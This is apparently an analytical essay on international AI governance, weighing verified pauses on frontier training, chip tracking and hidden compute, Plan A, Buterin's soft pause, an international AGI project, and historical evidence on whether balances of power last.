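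This equipment is not ready yet. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who has recommended grants to groups working on it, thinks it would take one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox cite Kokotajlo's estimate that the first hardware would cost several billion dollars and that each new data centre would then cost between 0.1% and 1% more, which is cheap for a treaty about superintelligence. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than money, since an inspector who can check a company's training run may also be able to steal its secrets.

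The treaty then limits the size of training runs, which it measures by the total number of calculations:

| Calculations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban is strict enough to stop anyone from training another model like DeepSeek's R1, though people could keep using those that exist. R1, from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit on computation to train. The limits fit the rule on chips fairly well. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second per chip, an unmonitored group of 16 H100s could pass the lower limit in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the upper one.

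Better algorithms can also make AI more capable without more chips. Over time this would undermine any fixed limit on training, so Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Governments would monitor these researchers through interviews, whistleblower protections and ordinary intelligence work. Permitted training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign that somebody had broken the rules.

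The scheme is weakest at checking limits on algorithm research. A data centre needs a power supply that outsiders can see, but a dozen people working on a new idea need very little that outsiders could see. Countries do restrict nuclear weapons research, which is easier because a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium. An efficient enough algorithm might not require anything comparably rare.

Plan A takes the opposite approach and would make companies publish their research. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that publication would help someone discover an algorithm that could run a superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted to limit advanced research to people with security clearances, and to have the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then know about the algorithm, and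 each could run it without telling the other. Kokotajlo was open to stricter rules if they had political support, but worried that limits on what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Neither approach seems safe if such an algorithm exists, though publication would at least warn everyone at the same time.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that some kinds of AI agreement can feasibly be checked, and that research now could make future checks cheaper and less of a security risk. Its conclusions are much more pessimistic for mobile devices that contain AI, particularly weapons. An army won't want foreign inspectors examining its drones, and drones are harder to find than large data centers, which stay in one place and can use as much power as a city.

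### How much could a cheat hide?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If a country had chips equivalent to ten million H100s and hid the other 1.5%, it could use the equivalent of 150,000 H100s in secret. At the same speed as before, those chips could pass the treaty's upper limit in under five hours. In six months, they could complete a training run more than 900 times the limit.

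The hidden chips would also need about 200 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to conceal in one place. The country could divide the chips among 100 two-megawatt sites that looked like ordinary factories or small data centres. Training across so many sites is slower and more awkward, but companies are getting better at it.

So even a very successful search could leave enough hidden chips for a secret project to break the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. Their halt would have to rely on inspectors finding the project later, through informers or intelligence work, and on the research ban keeping the project's methods out of date. Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips because legal projects would keep improving, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a secret one would need over a decade to become dominant.

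The 98.5% figure deserves only moderate confidence because it is a forecast of how well a future search would go, and nobody has tried one. Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure in their summary: about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. But a country that planned to cheat could leave some of them undeclared, and could also start moving chips elsewhere as soon as it expected an agreement.

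There is some evidence about how well chips can be traced. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cites reports that smugglers brought at least tens of thousands of Nvidia chips into China in 2025, despite American export controls. That is enough to matter to a secret project, although Epoch AI considers it far too few to close the gap with American companies. It is mildly reassuring that analysts can estimate the total at all. But Epoch AI also found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, so Nvidia's sales records will cover a shrinking share of Chinese chips, and Chinese companies hold the records for the chips replacing Nvidia's.

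Small errors in the estimate also matter a lot. If inspectors found 95% of the chips instead of 98.5%, the hidden stock in the example would rise from 150,000 to 500,000. Governments have cheated on this scale before. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. That treaty had no inspections, which is a good reason to insist on them, since a signature alone does little to prevent cheating.

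The United States could prepare for inspections before any treaty exists. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing without their cooperation. A government that already had a good independent estimate of a rival's computing power would find it easier to accept a deal, because it would notice if the rival declared far too little.

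### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A has a further safeguard called mutually assured compute destruction, which would let each government destroy the other's AI chips if it accepted losing its own in return. The two governments would agree on this vulnerability beforehand and build it in, whereas Hendrycks's threats of sabotage depend on a state finding a way to attack a rival's data centres. Kokotajlo wants the data centres built under the deal to be destroyed if the deal fails, so that a new race would start with roughly the chips that existed before the deal.

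If this worked, cheating would be much less tempting, because a state that was caught would lose most of its AI industry. But if each side destroyed all the chips it knew about, a country with a secret stock would own most of the world's working chips. Destroying only the newer data centres, as Kokotajlo suggests, would reduce this problem because both countries would keep their older chips.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong in July 2026, objects that Plan A explains how the governments could punish each other but not how they would settle a disagreement. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents argue and threaten each other on the phone until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

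The critic thinks no government would give a rival power over its economy on those terms. Trade agreements usually include a procedure for disputes, so that the stronger country can't win every argument by making threats. But such a procedure is hard to design for two superpowers, because every serious dispute would end in a tie and neither would want to give third countries the deciding vote.

The critique also questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles after launch, and each nuclear power knows the others can detect them too. AI has no equivalent alarm, so a government would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether a new training method is the start of an intelligence explosion. The government might destroy the chips over a false alarm, or wait too long because its experts were still arguing.

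A government might also use the weapon for other reasons. Suppose the American and Chinese economies are the same size, and AI data centres account for 40% of output in the United States but only 20% in China. If both lost their data centres, the Chinese economy would be a third larger than the American one. The critic thinks American politicians would foresee this. China, in turn, might worry that an unstable US president would use the weapon during an unrelated dispute.

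### Would China want this deal?

The AI Futures Project expects China to accept Plan A because it is behind in AI and would otherwise keep falling further behind. The critic is less sure, because China makes more electric cars, batteries, solar panels and industrial robots than the United States and generates more electricity. Its leaders may not believe that an American lead of about eight months in AI could outweigh these advantages, even if it could.

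Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, China would lose less than the United States from a ban on superintelligence. But it would also have less reason to let American inspectors into its data centres, or to give the United States a way to destroy them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead, which gives the United States its own reason to be reluctant.

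Replying to the critique, one of Plan A's authors wrote that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better system for making decisions if someone proposed one. In the meantime, he thought transparency and the threat of destruction would still significantly improve on an unregulated race. He conceded that the argument for China's interest in a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to see how dangerous a gap of a few months could be. But then the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind has more to gain from one.

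The critic answered that governments would not sign a deal without such a procedure, because they would be trading a vague and uncertain danger from AI for the certainty that a rival could wreck their economy. The critic seems right that governments would not sign, but the reply is stronger on whether a signed deal would be better than a race. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials from both countries in constant contact, much as American and Soviet officials coordinated during the Second World War. That might settle many small disputes before they reached the presidents, but the wartime allies also had a common enemy that neither doubted was real.

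The reply also depends on the country behind being a reliable partner. In the game-theory model, that country would rather both sides keep a pause than both race, but it also gains more than the leader from cheating. China might therefore be more eager than the United States to sign, but the United States would still have good reason to inspect.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. They signed nothing on AI at their first meeting, in Beijing in May, according to Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

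The United States and China made more progress in Washington in September. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' separate written statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". China announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American wording doesn't mean that the two countries have begun negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense.

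Those passages don't limit training or provide for inspections. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts considered the new working groups important because they could keep disputes from escalating. A channel for incidents would be useful under either proposal. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, someone in Washington could quickly explain that it was an accident.

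At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

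Neither the US nor China has explained how their understanding on military AI would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding concerns weapons, where Harack expects verification to face the most political resistance. A promise to keep humans in charge would be hard to check, because even a person who approves every target an AI suggests is technically involved in the decision.

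The United States and China are still in conflict over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved, and BigGo Finance says the United States tightened its restrictions just before they met. Any verified pause would require the two countries to manage chip production together, but the United States is currently trying to keep the best chips from China.

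None of this is a pause, or even a promise to negotiate one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The September agreement could count as a small first stage. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects this to slow China too, because much of its progress depends on American research.

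### What parallel projects would have to agree on

Parallel projects can continue without any of these negotiations, which is their main advantage in feasibility. But keeping them reasonably safe requires further measures, such as the common rule on speed that made the race in Gan's model much less dangerous.

American companies can't simply agree on such a rule among themselves, because antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promised to delay their next models by six months, a court might treat them as a cartel, even if safety was their only motive. Sharing the results of safety tests carries much less legal risk than fixing release dates. Congress could solve the problem by imposing the delay itself or by exempting safety agreements. An exemption would need careful limits, because companies allowed to coordinate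 releases could also use their meetings to keep out newcomers.

The government may also encourage cooperation that makes the projects less equal. IFP recommends that the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, which enforce American antitrust law, help AI companies stop foreign rivals from distilling their models. This would protect the companies' investments but make it harder for Chinese developers to stay close behind. Their closeness helps prevent an American company or the US government from becoming dominant.

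A common rule for American companies would be far easier to enforce than a treaty. The US government can demand documents, question employees under oath and take a company to court without China's consent. Including Chinese companies would require the two governments to check each other, with many of the same inspections as a pause.

In some ways those inspections would be harder than verifying a halt, which means checking that nobody is carrying out a large training run. To verify a common safety standard, inspectors would have to judge whether each company had tested its models well enough, and companies could disagree in good faith about what that means. A rule to keep the projects level would be harder still to verify, because inspectors would need to measure the capability of models that nobody outside the company has used. Inspectors' mistakes would do less harm, though, because a company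 that secretly broke a limit on the pace of development would still have competitors advancing at the permitted pace.

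## Would enforcing a pause create the dominant power it is meant to prevent?

When inspectors find an illegal data centre, someone has to shut it down, even if it belongs to a great power. One argument against pausing is that a lasting pause needs a body that can detect and stop every violator, and such a body could override everyone. On this argument, a lasting pause needs a single dominant power (a singleton), which is what its supporters are trying to avoid.

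The conclusion follows if both assumptions are true, but not if a pause can work despite some cheating or if the power to stop AI projects doesn't extend to anything else.

### How many people would someone have to watch?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He thinks more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, might use one whatever the punishment, so governments would have to catch every one of them beforehand.

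Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. If it is, the general remedy is extremely effective policing within each country, plus global governance strong enough to make every country take part.

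Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom acknowledges that it could also protect a despotic regime from rebellion. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused until an emergency, but he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government might use it to impose totalitarian rule.

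Like real nuclear weapons, frontier AI in 2026 requires materials that inspectors can trace, in this case thousands of specialised chips. Enforcers can therefore watch chip factories and data centres and leave most people alone. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Alexander, 2026) cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Nobody could do that secretly. A pause would need something like the Panopticon if a superintelligence were as easy to build as Bostrom's imaginary bomb. But Bostrom says that watching citizens helps much less when the danger comes from rival states, and he names AI as a possible example.

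Enforcers may not have to stop every violator either. One of Plan A's authors estimates in the LessWrong discussion *introduction for and reactions to plan a* that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. A project that small would probably fall behind the legal ones as Plan A's ceiling rose, so the objection applies more strongly to a halt than to a slowdown.

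The objection also gets stronger with time. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin suggests that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. The five-year figure is a guess, but governments enforcing a pause for decades might end up having to police laptops. Restricting research, as Scher and colleagues propose, would delay this but require governments to watch researchers too.

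### Could governments read everyone's AI conversations?

Plan A requires a lot of monitoring even without necklaces. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says that nearly all AI would run in data centres where governments could tap the cables and read the traffic as plain text. It points out that by then people would use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. A government that could read all this traffic would know almost everything worth knowing about its citizens and its opponents.

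Plan A offers some privacy through "zero data retention", which means companies keep no record of what users ask. But the critic says the plan limits this protection to the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, all running comparatively weak models. Another 100 million would have partial protection and 100 billion would have none. If the world reached all three limits, 99.9% of the computing power would be unprotected. Much of it would presumably run robots and research, so the share of private conversations at risk could be much smaller. But people couldn't avoid the monitoring by running an advanced model themselves, because Plan A bans new open-weight ones.

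Alexander thinks the talk of dystopia is overblown. He compares the chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation. He also notes that conversations with AI aren't very private now. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, it emerged that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated months earlier whether to tell the police about the killer's use of ChatGPT.

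The comparison with medicines is convincing for chip factories but not for cables. Monitoring cables could expose private conversations, whereas inspecting a Xanax factory doesn't reveal what patients tell their doctors. One reader of the critique pointed out that the US government can already make companies hand over conversations, but only if it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing. To spy more widely, it would have to lie to the company about its reasons, but it wouldn't need to persuade anyone if it had its own access to the hardware.

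A Plan A author from the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative the project had considered except Plan S, the indefinite halt. With no deal, fewer companies in fewer countries would have frontier AI, and the public would know less about how governments used it. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project also expects that a race would leave a tiny group in control of the world's only superintelligences for some months, even if the winner's AI were obedient. During that time, nobody could stop the group from reading whatever it wanted.

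This is a good reply to people who prefer the race, but not to those who would choose a halt. The author also conceded that Plan A would still work fairly well with much more private use and no ban on open-weight models, which implies that enforcement doesn't require most of the reading. Inspectors need to know whether chips are secretly training a new model. An automatic check could report that and nothing else, although citizens would still need some way to confirm that their government hadn't added a second cable.

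### Who would defend the safeguards?

Another reader objected more generally that for any "Plan X" that prevents an AI catastrophe without concentrating power, there is a similar "Plan X*" that also prevents the catastrophe but gives power to whoever carries it out. Governments, the reader argued, would always gain by choosing Plan X*. One example is Plan A without its privacy rules. Alexander worries about another, in which a government bans open-weight models but never requires companies to publish their research, even though publication is supposed to keep power spread out.

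The claim is too strong as it stands, because it treats everyone who carries out the plan as one actor. If the United States stopped publishing its companies' research, China would lose out and could threaten to leave the deal, so safeguards that protect one government from another have a powerful defender. Privacy rules are the safeguards most likely to disappear, because they protect citizens from all the governments, and no government loses when its rivals spy on their own people.

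Plan A answers that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them democratic, would be much less bad than one global dictator. That is true, and voters in a democracy could insist on privacy, but they would have to do so while the government still needed their support.

### Inspectors without armies

One way to keep an enforcer from becoming a ruler is to divide the job among separate bodies, as the nuclear inspection system does. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count nuclear material, install cameras and report what they find, but they have no troops. The agency's board can refer a violation to the United Nations Security Council, where governments decide whether to impose sanctions or authorise force.

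The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear programs for more than half a century without becoming a dominant power. So a body can detect violations of a global agreement without being able to override everyone. But the system has not stopped every violator. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. That failure was tolerable because a few bombs don't let North Korea conquer other countries. A single illegal superintelligence might end the balance of power, so AI inspectors would need support from someone willing to act quickly.

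A great power would probably enforce the pause. The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any action against themselves, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the same five keep their nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites without the council's authorisation. Relying on inspectors without armies would not create a new dominant power, but it would leave enforcement to the states that are already strongest.

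Bostrom describes two ways for a world authority to prevent nuclear war. It could order states to dismantle their weapons and send inspectors wherever necessary, or it could do this and also keep its own arsenal in case anyone cheated. An authority with the only nuclear weapons on Earth would clearly be a singleton, whereas one with only inspectors would depend on its members to enforce its orders. For the purposes of his vulnerable world hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose order in an emergency would also be enough, even if that arrangement were unfair.

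Plan A is closer to the inspectors. As Rodriguez and Cox explain, it has no single global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and everyone can check what the others are doing. Eventually, software in the chips would let either the United States or China halt them at any time. This protects the two countries from each other, but it protects other countries much less. If Washington and Beijing agreed, they could switch off a French or Brazilian data centre, and no one could switch it back on. The rest of the world would therefore depend on the two governments continuing to disagree, because a coalition that acts as one can be a singleton.

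### Buterin's soft pause

Buterin's design keeps any one country from controlling a pause alone. *d/acc* proposes first making people legally liable for the damage their AI does and, if that isn't enough, creating a way to cut the world's computing power by about 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a small security chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received three digital signatures every week, each from a different major international body, at least one of which would have no connection to any military.

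The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not approve one company's chips without approving everyone's. Buterin cares about this because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety laws. Exceptions are harder to make when the rule is built into the hardware. Inspectors would check at random that the security chips were in place.

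Since all three signatures are necessary, any one body can stop the chips. Suppose each body independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to sign in a given year and a 50% chance of wrongly signing in a real emergency. The table compares Buterin's rule with one that requires only two signatures.

| Signatures needed | Chance of a mistaken shutdown in a year | Chance that chips keep running in an emergency |
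|---|---|---|
| All three | 14% | 12.5% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 50% |

Buterin's rule is much better at stopping a dangerous AI, but it also makes blackmail easier. A government that controlled just one of the bodies could threaten to withhold its signature unless the world met some demand. Carrying out the threat would stop that government's own data centres too, so it would be more believable from a country that hardly used AI.

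Worse, three corrupt bodies working together could publicly refuse to sign while secretly sending valid signatures to one favoured government, whose chips would then be the only ones running. Buterin mentions an optional defence in which the hardware would require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read. Every other owner could then copy the signatures. This defence seems too important to be optional, since without it the promise that everyone stops together depends on the honesty of the three bodies.

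As with mutually assured compute destruction, a government would gain by hiding chips that the shutdown didn't reach. If the pause removed 99% of the world's computing power, hidden chips equal to 1% of the original total would match everything left elsewhere, and they would be much better suited to training AI. Older chips are an obvious source, because Buterin's lock applies to new hardware. A country with its own chip factories could also make new chips without the lock. The scheme therefore needs nearly the same inspections as any other pause.

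Buterin admits that the scheme has holes and calls it a stopgap. He wants to use the extra time to build defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation. The short duration is also a safeguard. Signatories that can stop most industrial AI for a year or two have a lot of power, but they can't see what people do with AI or use the stopped chips themselves.

### One project for everyone

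Policing many projects is difficult, so some people would allow only one. If many countries ran that project, it would be the kind of consortium that Buterin expected to become a minimal world government. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares a project of this type, run mainly by democracies, with three alternatives and tentatively favours it.

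| Alternative | What the international project does better | What it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Limits any one country's power, has more legitimacy and may have a longer lead | More bureaucracy, and more people who could leak secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | Less racing, more time for safety and perhaps better security | More concentrated power and less innovation |
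| A project run by the United Nations | Easier to achieve, with fewer concessions to dictatorships | Less legitimacy, and less chance that China joins |

Forethought models its proposal on Intelsat, the international organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project. The US would hold 52% of the shares and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

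The second condition is the main limit on US control. The other founders would have only 15% of the shares between them, and companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought all 23% on sale and only voting shares counted, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, just over two thirds. It would still need five other founders to agree, so any four of them could block a major decision.

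Written rules might not restrain a country that had half the data centres on its territory. Forethought therefore proposes giving the leaders of every founding country a kill switch for the data centres and dividing the encrypted model weights among the founders, so that no country could use them alone. The kill switches are probably the more useful protection, because a model normally has to be decrypted while it runs and the US could seize running copies. But the US might refuse to let New Zealand shut down its most valuable machines. A footnote in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. The US could accept that more easily, but it could also more easily withstand the loss of those chips.

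The project would also need to police outsiders. The draft treaty forbids members to train models with more than 10²⁷ calculations without approval, and non-members that did so would lose AI-related trade. Enforcing this requires much the same detection as a pause, but the enforcer would also have the world's most capable AI. Forethought tells the US that joining would entrench American dominance in AI. China could join, but not as a founder, and it would have good reason to see the project as a threat. Forethought recognises that outsiders who fear a world government might steal the weights, neglect safety or attack. It wants to offer them benefits and guarantees of their sovereignty, but those guarantees would come from the actor they feared.

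Governments would have to replace the treaty within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. A deadline is sensible, but by then the project might be much stronger than anyone trying to enforce the deadline. The note's author has since become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. A single project clearly carries a greater risk of dominance than a pause with divided enforcement.

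### Forbidding and ruling

The power to forbid starts to become a power to rule when its holder can choose whom to punish and nobody can appeal. A restaurant inspector can close a kitchen that has rats, but has no authority over the owner's politics, and a court can overturn the closure. A corrupt inspector, however, can demand money from one owner and ignore the rats next door.

Under Buterin's scheme, the signatories could cut AI computing power only for everyone at once. They would find it hard to extort money from a single chip owner, but they could still threaten everyone together. How much they could demand would depend on how well people could manage without AI. In 2026, losing most AI computing power for a year would be very expensive, but farms, hospitals and armies could keep working. If machines did nearly all the work, people might accept almost any demand to keep the chips running.

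Under Plan A, the economy would depend more on AI every year, so the ability to switch off chips would confer more power too. This counts in favour of a halt, which needs stricter detection but would leave the rest of the world with less to lose by defying the enforcer. In either case, the power to forbid would stay separate from the power to rule only while the enforcer relied on people who could refuse its orders, rather than on armies of obedient machines.

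## How long would each arrangement last?

An enforcer that relies on human soldiers and officials in 2026 may not need them in 2046, and rivals that are evenly matched today may not stay that way. How well a pause or a set of parallel projects would preserve a balance of power over time depends on how likely it is to fail in a given year and what happens if it does.

### Small risks add up

If an arrangement has the same chance of failing, p, every year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ.

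| Chance of failure each year | Chance of surviving 10 years | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |

A treaty with a 95% chance of surviving each year would probably end within 14 years. That risk is tolerable for a pause that only has to last a decade, but not for a balance of power that has to last as long as civilisation does.

The table uses a constant risk, but the risk will probably change. Suppose it starts at 5% a year and falls by a tenth of its value each year, perhaps because inspectors get better and the two sides come to trust each other. The chance that the arrangement never fails is then about 60%. If the risk grows instead, a low starting risk doesn't help for long. So whether the risk rises or falls matters at least as much as its level in the first year.

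### What a failure leaves behind

When a pause breaks down, companies start training again and the race resumes. Somebody might win, but the competitors might also stay level, or governments might agree to stop again. If a balance of power breaks down, one actor can impose its will on everyone else, and it may never have to give up that power if machines do its policing and fighting.

This asymmetry could make a pause safer than a balance even if the pause is more likely to fail. Nobody has good estimates of the probabilities, but suppose a pause has a 10% chance of failing each year and a balance has a 5% chance. If 30% of failed pauses and 80% of failed balances lead to permanent domination or catastrophe, the yearly risk of an irreversible loss is 3% for the pause and 4% for the balance. The pause becomes riskier if more than 40% of its failures are irreversible.

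A pause that broke down would probably be hard to restore. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Barnett considers four of them reversible, such as a refusal to accept inspections, and five almost impossible to reverse. One of the five is training a catastrophically dangerous model, or one that could help build such a model. Anyone can copy a model, and the weights of the largest open ones take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. No government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. If a pause broke down for six months and somebody trained such a model, a new treaty could not restore the old situation.

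A pause might also fail because a secret project succeeds. Whoever broke the pause might then already be dominant, leaving no race to return to.

Failures of a balance of power have often been temporary. Napoleon controlled most of continental Europe in 1812, and a coalition had defeated him for good by 1815. The case for an asymmetry therefore depends on AI making domination permanent, as Bostrom and Buterin fear it could. If a dominant power could still lose its dominance, a failed balance would be terrible but reversible.

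A pause needs a balance of power too, because the United States and China could hold each other to it only while each was strong enough to punish the other for cheating. However, a pause removes the most likely cause of a sudden change in that balance.

### Can rivals stay balanced forever?

David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in a 2026 essay that the world will probably enter "military unipolarity", roughly a worldwide monopoly on violence, within the lifetimes of people now alive. He doesn't quite call this a world government, because countries might still govern themselves in other matters.

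Matolcsi thinks a never-ending cold war is possible but unlikely. For one to last, he argues, hostile great powers would have to keep large armies and point missiles at one another indefinitely, while their AIs became more powerful and their rivalry spread into space. In all that time, either no side could ever gain a decisive lead, or every side that gained one would have to decide not to use it.

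Matolcsi thinks that even a cooperative scheme such as Plan A would end in unipolarity. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and advanced technology might eventually let small countries build weapons just as terrible. His example is a future bioweapons programme in Eritrea. A prominent safety researcher suggested to him that people could wait out such a threat in large, comfortable bunkers, or have protective nanobots injected. Matolcsi expects voters to reject both ideas and ask why nobody stops Eritrea instead. A coalition with far better AI could stop it, and would then have close to a monopoly on force.

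This example assumes that defence against new weapons would be either weak or intolerable. Buterin is more hopeful. In *d/acc*, he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out in two months because most buildings filter their air and pocket devices detect the virus. It is enough for 60% of people to put on a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. If defence can be that easy, many powers could coexist without any having to disarm the others. But an engineered disease could be much worse than the one in his story, and these measures would not protect anyone from missiles.

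One of Matolcsi's readers replied with the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that unipolarity may seem natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine than decentralised ones. A commenter on one of Ngo's posts wrote that people who worry about AI tend to assert, without demonstrating it, that a balance among many powers must collapse. Such balances have been durable among European states since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and among plankton, where many species share the same water without one driving out the rest.

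Matolcsi replied that the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states at the time of that peace. The same territory now has about seven, and nearly all of them belong to both the European Union and NATO. This is good evidence that small states tend to merge or be absorbed, but weaker evidence that the process ends with a single state. When most of the German states united in 1871, they formed a country strong enough to try to dominate Europe, and outside powers defeated it twice. The number of states worldwide has also grown since then. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up.

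Ngo's point explains why people might believe in unipolarity too readily, but it doesn't show that a balance would survive. Matolcsi's argument is strongest if the yearly risk of collapse stays above some minimum, because almost any such risk becomes a near certainty over enough centuries. He gives reasons to expect a high risk while AI is improving fast, but fewer to think it would stay high once progress levelled off and every power had the same technology.

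### Russell's prediction

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In "The Future of Mankind", which UnHerd (2021) dates to 1950, he predicted that before the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable happened, human life would end, civilisation would collapse after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would unite the world and hold all the major weapons. He expected an atomic war once the Soviet Union had a considerable store of bombs.

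None of the three happened. One of Matolcsi's readers suggested that Russell was half right, because the United States had no serious rival in 2000. But China and Russia had nuclear weapons then, so the United States could not have imposed its will on them, and its advantage has since shrunk.

Matolcsi thinks Russell underestimated how stable military technology would be. Hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons in 2000, and nobody had built a reliable defence against long-range missiles. Politicians came to accept that nobody could win a nuclear war. A reader objected that bombs had become about a thousand times more powerful in the meantime. The reader also attributed some of the stability to cooperation that Russell had not expected, such as the 1972 treaty limiting the superpowers' missile defences. Both explanations should worry supporters of parallel projects. If the balance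 held because defences stayed poor, an AI that could design good ones might end it.

Russell was badly overconfident, but his failed prediction doesn't prove that the danger was small, because the world may also have been lucky. Matolcsi guesses that there was about a 50% chance of either a nuclear war or something close to a world government by 2000. Spread evenly over 50 years, that is a risk of about 1.4% a year.

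### How often balances have held

Kenneth Waltz, an influential international relations theorist, argued that it is nearly impossible for one power to dominate for long, because other states copy whatever makes the leader strong and form coalitions against it. Millidge similarly expects that AIs would combine against a leader. Waltz based his view on Europe and the global system that grew out of it.

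The theory fits other parts of the world badly. William Wohlforth and colleagues tested it in 2007 on eight cases outside modern Europe, spanning more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency toward balance. In a companion book, Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and Wohlforth surveyed more than 40 systems of states over 7,500 years. According to Oxford University Press's *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), they found balanced and unbalanced outcomes about equally common. Most systems moved toward domination by one power, which sometimes lasted for centuries, and Europe was the exception.

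China is the most striking example. The state of Qin conquered its rivals in 221 BC, ending a long period in which several states had competed much as European ones later did. China broke into rival states again after the Han dynasty fell in AD 220, and apart from a few decades it stayed divided until 589. Oxford University Press's article therefore goes too far in saying that China never returned to such competition. Still, unity became the norm, and every division eventually ended.

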